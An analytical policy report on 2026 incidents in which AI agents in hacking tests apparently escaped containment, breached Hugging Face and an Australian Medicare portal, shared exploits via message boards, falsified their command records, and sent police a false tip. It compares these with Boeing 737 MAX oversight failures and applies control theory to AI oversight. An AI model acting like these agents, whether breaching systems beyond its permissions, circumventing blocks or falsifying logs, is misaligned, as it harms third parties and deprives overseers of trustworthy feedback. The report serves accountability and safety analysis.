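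On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline the same day, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and set up a new message board.

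The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion. By then the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

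OpenAI began to trace the attack to itself on 19 July, after another alert about unusual activity on its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI shut the test down that day and made a public statement on 21 July.

OpenAI made two of the four kinds of control mistake. On 27 June nobody ordered a stop when one was needed, and in July the company ended a justified stop too early, after two days. The first mistake is more understandable than it seems in hindsight, because an engineer who sees hacking during a hacking test may think the test is working.

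The second mistake came from missing feedback. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of it, and of the importance of the agents' messages, when they dealt with the second alert. If so, the leaders were repairing a server when the larger problem was that the agents were sharing what they learned, so hundreds could use a weakness that one had found. NASA's managers were in a similar position before the *Challenger* launch.

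### OpenAI's account and the outside review

OpenAI says the attack was a by-product of models trying to solve the test. In a summary published with the technical report, it describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them. It stresses that the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. Staff had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. It also accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

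OpenAI's claim about its public products is plausible, but it means that the company gave a very capable model weaker oversight during a hacking test than it gives the models it sells.

METR and Redwood Research, two research non-profits, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. They found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal answers.

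Outsiders can learn much less from the review about OpenAI's managers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the decisions after both early alerts. The researchers did not review OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company first knew of the agents' behaviour. Outsiders therefore still depend on OpenAI to learn what it knew and decided, which an accident investigator would most want to check.

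### What the layers above management knew

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, had good reason to want to know about the alerts. There appears to be no public record of what it learned or when. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions regular reports to executive leadership, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but not the committee. Directors may have received private briefings that the company saw no need to mention.

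Even a well-informed committee would have struggled to use that power against ExploitGym, because OpenAI was never going to release the research model. The company's full board could have ordered management to stop the test, but only if somebody had told it about the alerts in the two weeks between 27 June and the attack.

| Layer | Responsibility | What it learned, and when | What it did | What it lacked |
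|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Contain the agents and stop unsafe tests | Staff saw alerts on 27 June and 5 July; the company found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Let the first run continue, paused tests for two days, shut ExploitGym down on 20 July | A reliable way for responders' findings to reach leaders |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversee safety in development and release | Not public | No order made public | An explicit power to halt internal tests |
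| State officials | Receive reports of critical incidents and enforce state law | OpenAI's statement of 21 July, if not earlier | 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence in August; California sued in November | A clear duty on OpenAI to report, and a power to inspect |
| Federal agencies | Enforce consumer protection and criminal law | OpenAI's statement of 21 July, if not earlier | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas in October | A general law requiring incident reports |
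| European Commission | Supervise models with systemic risk | OpenAI told it shortly before the public statement | Held talks, then requested detailed information | A power to fine before 2 August, and clear authority over tests before release |
| Courts | Decide the disputes that parties bring | Claimants raised the breach in late September | No order by early December | Any information until someone sued |

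Every layer above management learned of the attack after it was over, except possibly the committee, whose knowledge is not public. Faster regulators would not have prevented it, because they had no report to act on. OpenAI's own staff, who had the first alert 14 days before the attack began, could have prevented it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes this kind of safety test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, also judges that the attack falls below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and that even a mandatory report would contain little more than a summary.

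A state lawyer could still argue that SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers required OpenAI to file a report. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified the record of their commands so that they appeared to have run different ones. The clause exempts tests meant to provoke deception, but OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking. METR also described the falsification as small in scale, though, so the state might struggle to show that it raised the risk of catastrophe.

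OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California keeps these reports confidential, and no public record appears to show whether its Office of Emergency Services received one.

European Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so it told the Commission almost immediately after finding out. A deadline of two or five days would not have made it report sooner.

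That early contact may not have been the written incident report that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. The Commission appears to have confirmed only one report from OpenAI, about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission's spokesman confirmed in September that the Commission had OpenAI's report, but would not say when it had arrived.

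Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* think the attack falls under the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the European market. The exclusion fits the research prototype better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI sells a version of Sol to the public. If the Act applies, the attack probably met the Code's definition of a serious incident.

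The Commission has since considered the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and requested detailed information from both, according to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx summarises. It is not public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions, which carry a stronger duty to answer. The Commission does not appear to have found a breach of the Act or fined either company.

### Had people lost control?

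OpenAI had not lost control of its agents under the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. Once the company's leaders understood what was happening, they ordered a shutdown and it worked. Staff blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and by 23 July reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

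However, the shutdown also involved removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and on 29 July responders found and shut down another version from the same model family. An organisation that cannot list every running copy of a model will struggle to confirm that it has stopped them all.

Carlucci and colleagues' definition is harder to satisfy because it requires people to be able to halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents in late June, but its staff did not see the need until after the harm, which is close to passive loss of control.

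The attack is much weaker evidence about whether agents could defeat people trying to shut them down, because nobody at OpenAI ordered a general shutdown of the research models until after the attack. The falsified records are the most worrying sign on this point, because auditors and monitoring software rely on such records. If agents falsified them more often, a safety team could believe it had control when it did not.

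Researchers had seen models cheat in tests before, and some critics dismissed those cases as artificial. A commentary by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points out that the attack did real harm to a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI is also unlikely to have set up the situation to produce this result.

### Incidents found in old records

Anthropic responded to the Hugging Face attack by reviewing more than 140,000 of its test runs. Hardwareluxx reports that the company found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' working systems. Anthropic had meant to isolate these tests from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. The systems the models entered had weak passwords or required none.

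The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's staff wrongly believed from the start that their test had one, much as the Three Mile Island operators wrongly believed that their valve was closed. Better-behaved models would have helped in both cases, but Anthropic could also have prevented its incidents by checking the connection.

Problems continued in October, when Anthropic's models were caught trying to gain access to government websites and one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

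When OpenAI disclosed the July attack, only it and Anthropic had publicly reported models escaping containment. KQED cautioned that similar incidents could have happened at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers that had reported none. A company that does not search its records will have few incidents to report, so a regulator that ranked developers by number of reports might penalise the most diligent ones.

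OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 million gigabytes of data, using its own models and around 7,000 specialised processors. A regulator repeating this search would need access to those records and more than $15 million a month.

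### The Medicare portal

One incident that OpenAI's review uncovered shows how long such information can take to reach a government. In June, OpenAI assigned an agent to research spending on medicine in Australia. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

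OpenAI gave notice of the breach 83 days after it happened, based on the Australian-time sequence in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. News reports usually date the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which are 84 days apart, but the first date is in Californian time and the second is in Australian time.

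| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
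| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |

Almost two-thirds of the delay before Services Australia received the email, 54 days, passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Legal deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened this period. If OpenAI had reported within California's limit of 15 days from discovery, Services Australia would have had the email by day 69, or by day 59 under a five-day limit. To discover the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely while they worked.

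OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting security flaws. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing, but the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They then treated it as an ordinary security report to verify and rated its impact as low. This was a reasonable judgement about the data, but the staff missed the wider importance of an AI agent entering a government system without permission.

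The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved it. The adviser added that "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An official can have good reasons for such an agreement, such as allowing time to fix the weakness, but it would also have kept information from the public and other governments for longer.

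### The Australian inquiry

A joint committee of Australia's parliament that was already examining AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. He said it had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

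Kwon's explanation describes a real difficulty, because an early report may be wrong, and officials will stop reading a company's reports if it sends many false alarms. But Services Australia could have taken an old statistics website offline within hours of a two-line warning, without knowing why the agent had behaved as it did.

On 12 October the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* notes that the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the letter. The government announced on 10 November that it would make frontier developers operating in Australia report incidents promptly and accept independent evaluation, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules.

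The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. One would stop regulators from penalising a company based on information it was forced to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on other evidence. This would reduce a developer's incentive to hide its mistakes, but it might also protect a careless company that reported promptly.

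A separate urgent review by a government task force produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. UA.News, citing The Guardian, reports that these include considering a new criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that their models then cause. None of this was law in early December, and the government planned to introduce legislation in 2027. Still, Australia had a detailed plan for a regulator about two months after a minor breach.

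### American inquiries in December

The Federal Trade Commission had taken early steps towards an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly planned to seek testimony from their top executives. No finding or charge appears to have become public by early December.

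Consumer law fits claims about marketing better than an escape from an internal test, since Hugging Face was not harmed as a buyer of the models being tested. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and he prefers to treat AI as a tool that does what someone tells it. That approach focuses on the company, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the agency would probably have to base a case on how OpenAI ran its tests or what it told the public about them.

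Members of Congress mostly asked OpenAI for information. House members requested its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the models' risks. OpenAI responded to senators' questions by pointing to its investigation and published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

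Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation on 9 September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. In one question, he asked why the company continued testing after seeing signs of trouble, a decision he called "reckless". By OpenAI's own account, staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, which partly supports him. The account does not show that senior executives knew, which is one reason to demand the internal documents.

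Hawley's investigation appears to have published no findings by early December, and he will soon lose his chairmanship. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on 3 January 2027, gaining subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The new majority will include Greg Casar, a House Democrat who complained to Altman that six days of supervised access for chosen investigators was no substitute for public release.

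## How did the same layers fail in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Most inquiries into the 2026 AI incidents are unfinished, but investigators have had years to study the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and Boeing's board oversaw the company. Prosecutors and courts then spent more than seven years dealing with the aftermath.

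### The software

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on both the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

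The Lion Air plane had shown the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know that using them had saved the earlier flight.

### What the FAA was not told

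The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. From 2009, it let Boeing choose and manage these employees. They represented the FAA when checking a design against its rules, but Boeing paid them and supervised their careers. About 1,500 people worked in this programme, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

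At first MCAS operated only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during this work, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In control terms, the FAA gave an order that created the hazard when it certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Some of the people responsible had an outdated understanding of the aircraft at the time.

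Boeing had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It had told airlines that 737 pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too.

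Boeing also had a much earlier warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but House investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

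JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors in the committee's report. The Democratic staff who wrote the report also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it served the company it was supposed to regulate. Capture may explain why the agency delegated so much, but even a much tougher official could have approved the MAX if nobody had told her how MCAS had changed.

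### Why the FAA did not ground the MAX

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to cut power to a stabiliser that moved by itself. The order did not mention MCAS. In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds.

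Officials let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. Few MAXs were in service yet, so the estimate implied that another crash within months was unlikely. But it relied on an assumption about pilots similar to Boeing's, and the second crash came 97 days after the estimate. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but the plane was going too fast for them to move it by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

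China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. For the 135 days since the first crash, it had failed to give an order that was needed.

### What Boeing's directors did not ask

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their duty of oversight. On 7 September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She ruled before any trial, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, though many of them came from Boeing's own board papers.

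On those facts, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The board therefore resembled that of Blue Bell, the ice cream company, although Boeing made a far more complicated product.

The directors first held a call about the Lion Air crash 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to postpone any internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. They could have demanded a full account of MCAS or told management to stop deliveries, but they did neither before the second crash.

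The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their liability insurers paid to Boeing. According to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), one of the lead plaintiffs called it the largest settlement of an oversight case in Delaware. The amount was only about 1% of the more than $20 billion that Boeing attributed to the grounding.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) explains why the directors paid nothing themselves. Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the shareholders, told the judge that the directors had $550 million of insurance, which was more than the directors most likely to be found liable could pay. He said that if the shareholders had insisted on personal payments, they could not have reached a settlement that used the insurance.

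Friedlander also thought it would have been very hard to hold any director liable for the first crash. The stronger claim was that directors should have seen the need for more oversight after it. He was defending a deal he had negotiated, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of his case. But if he was right, the duty of oversight gives directors much less reason to worry about a first disaster than about a second.

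The settlement also changed how Boeing's board learns about safety. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, the board must have at least three directors with relevant experience, such as in aviation, engineering or product safety, and Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer must report to a board committee. The page also describes an ombudsperson who hears employees' safety concerns, including about interference in work delegated by the FAA.

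### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Although prosecutors had found that Boeing misled the FAA, they did not appoint an independent monitor and relied on the company to report its own compliance to the Justice Department.

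In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. He objected to the deal's diversity provision and to the small role the deal gave the court in choosing and supervising a monitor.

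In May 2025, after the change of president, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Boeing plead guilty. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the new terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing.

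O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He still dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 (eTurboNews, *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal*). He reasoned that a judge cannot block a dismissal merely for disagreeing with the government about the public interest (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

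Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the case, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 supported the deal (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The court upheld the dismissal and later refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Families' claims for compensation went ahead separately. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash and the families gave up punitive damages, so any trials would decide only how much Boeing had to pay. In one, a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. An agreement like Boeing's gets money to families more reliably, but it removes the need to show in court who at Boeing knew what.

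| Outcome | Date | Time since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Second crash | 10 March 2019 | 132 days |
| The FAA grounds the MAX | 13 March 2019 | 135 days |
| Final House committee report | 16 September 2020 | 1 year 11 months |
| Certification reform becomes law | 27 December 2020 | 2 years 2 months |
| Prosecutors agree to defer the criminal case | 7 January 2021 | 2 years 2 months |
| Delaware ruling against the directors | 7 September 2021 | 2 years 10 months |
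| Judge approves the directors' settlement | 23 February 2022 | 3 years 4 months |
| Judge rejects Boeing's guilty plea | 5 December 2024 | 6 years 1 month |
| Judge dismisses the criminal charge | 6 November 2025 | 7 years |
| Appeals court upholds the dismissal | 31 March 2026 | 7 years 5 months |

### How the failures fed one another

Boeing's promise to airlines discouraged its staff from telling the FAA about MCAS, so the FAA approved a manual that left it out and pilots did not know it existed. The board had no channel for learning of the 2012 simulator result. After the first crash, the directors waited for the regulators' findings while the regulators relied on Boeing's analysis and its promised fix, so each could take the other's lack of alarm as a sign that the aircraft was safe.

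The courts could not intervene before the first crash because nobody had brought them a case about MCAS. The fear of liability should still have influenced Boeing, which stood to lose billions of dollars. But a company also considers how likely a loss is, and Boeing's managers apparently believed that pilots would cope with a faulty MCAS. A larger fine would not have corrected that belief, though it might have given them more reason to check it.

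### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of it. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their employer from interfering with their work.

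These rules address the main gaps in what the FAA knew about MCAS, but they have not ended the pressure on Boeing's staff. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that some employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than half an hour of its revenue at the 2024 rate, for a series of violations. In one, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a plane so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet standards.

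The law required new airliners certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress later exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers also test their own products under pressure from competitors. The Boeing employees who did this at least had a legal duty to represent the FAA, while a developer's testers normally answer only to the developer. Like MCAS, an AI model no longer matches what was approved if its developer trains it further after the tests.

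In 2026, by OpenAI's account, word of the agents' message board did not reach the company's leaders in time, much as information had failed to reach the top at Boeing. A safety committee helps only if someone is required to send it such findings. Boeing's board was also wrong to wait for outside investigators, and an AI developer's board would have even less reason to wait, because regulators learn about its models mostly from the company itself.

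Other parts of the comparison are less favourable to AI. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an authority certifies it, and regulators could ground all 387 MAXs in service because they knew where each one was. No American agency licenses frontier models, and OpenAI had trouble finding every running version of its research models. Aviation also has agreed standards, such as the rule that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, usually read as less than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet measure an AI agent's chance of escape anywhere near that precisely.

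AI is easier to control than aircraft in one respect, because a developer that hosts its own model can switch it off within minutes and restore it the next day. Grounding the MAX disrupted airlines for 20 months. Pausing a model by mistake therefore does less harm, so directors and officials can justify acting on weaker evidence than the FAA wanted in March 2019.

They may need to, because evidence about AI is harder to trust. Independent investigators recovered the flight recorders from both crashes, and a part of the Ethiopian plane's tail showed that the stabiliser had been pushing the nose down. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers worked mainly from records that OpenAI held. They found that some agents had falsified their own records.

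## How do failures at the top lead to loss of control below?

A regulator's or board's mistakes affect an AI system by changing what other people do or don't do. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists four ways control can fail at any level: nobody sets the constraint, the orders are inadequate, the level below doesn't carry them out, or feedback gets lost or misread. Frontier AI adds difficulties, such as how fast a model acts and its ability to influence the people overseeing it.

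### A constraint nobody set

If nobody above them sets a limit, people lower down decide for themselves according to their own goals. Engineers at Alder, the invented developer, have a July deadline and no rule on how much of the company's network an agent may use. They will probably give the agent whatever access gets the work done, which can become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule.

Gaps can persist even when most people want them filled. Barrett and colleagues point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Voting in a small committee shows the difficulty:

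| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licences | Audits | No rule |
| B | Audits | No rule | Licences |
| C | No rule | Licences | Audits |

Two of the committee's three members prefer licences to audits, two prefer audits to no rule, and two prefer no rule to licences. Each option loses to another, so the committee may end up with no rule because it started with none. Real legislatures can often resolve such a cycle by bargaining, and the obstacles in Washington are usually simpler.

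### An order that comes too late

The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act until August 2026, 32 months after negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. METR, one of the non-profits that examined the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(32/T) in 32 months.

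| Doubling time | Doublings in 32 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025 | 4.6 | 24-fold |
| 4 months, a common estimate in 2026 | 8 | 256-fold |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 | 10.9 | About 1,900-fold |

If a model could manage a five-minute task when the negotiators finished, its successor could manage a two-hour task at the slowest of these rates, and a 21-hour task if the manageable task length doubled every four months.

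METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by May 2026. It also corrected its method in March, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Most of its tasks are self-contained software problems that a computer can score, so a model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do two days of ordinary office work. A 256-fold longer horizon also does not make a model 256 times as dangerous. The calculation shows only that lawmakers in 2023 were writing rules for very different systems from those the Commission now supervises.

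General duties tend to withstand such a delay better than detailed rules. Rasmussen (1997) wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. US workplace law therefore also has a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is similarly general and should remain useful for longer than the Act's computation threshold, but the company has to work out what the duty means for each new model.

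Controllers closer to the model face shorter delays but also have less time to act. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller who cannot react fast enough has to act on predictions, and people are poor at predicting how complex AI systems will behave. A board that hears staff concerns once a quarter learns of a problem about six weeks late on average, so it depends on standing orders.

### Bad feedback and outdated beliefs

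Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In the 2026 incidents, some feedback was missing, because OpenAI's leaders did not hear about the agents' message board, and some was false, because agents falsified records of their own commands.

Feedback can also become unreliable even when no one falsifies it. Carlucci and colleagues describe an engineer who reviews an agent's code and the agent's explanation of it. Even a careful reviewer tends to check whether the code matches the explanation, and may not ask whether the explanation makes sense. Agents also write tests and documentation, which later reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook one kind of flaw, their tests won't catch it either, and the directors could receive an honest report that every test had passed.

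A process model can become outdated as soon as a company replaces an AI model with a better one. Carlucci and colleagues note that the monitoring software may still have settings chosen for the old model's behaviour. Legislators' process models also become outdated, but more slowly. A law that identifies dangerous models by their training computation depends on the belief that danger rises with computation, and developers can weaken that link by getting more ability out of the same amount.

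People can also overrate an AI system. A company that relies on one model to monitor another may reduce human checks before the monitor is good enough to replace them.

### Controllers that conflict or wait for each other

In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. Leveson uses the case to show how a control structure can fail when its parts change at different speeds, even when each change makes sense on its own.

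Controllers can also give a company incompatible orders. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy obligations. A more dangerous conflict would arise if a court told Alder to preserve a model's weights as evidence while a safety regulator wanted every copy destroyed.

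Controllers that agree can fail by relying on each other, as Boeing's directors and the Federal Aviation Administration did after the first 737 MAX crash. If one careful reviewer catches 90% of dangerous models, two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss. This mistake could happen with the White House's voluntary tests, which cover only hacking ability. A director who hears that the government has tested a model could wrongly assume that someone has checked whether it resists shutdown.

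### Drift under competition

Rasmussen thought that major accidents often happen because working habits gradually become more dangerous, rather than because independent errors happen to coincide. Workers have some freedom in how they meet their targets. Management pushes them to cut costs, and they naturally look for ways to save effort. Their habits therefore move towards the limit of safe operation, and usually nobody can see exactly where that limit is.

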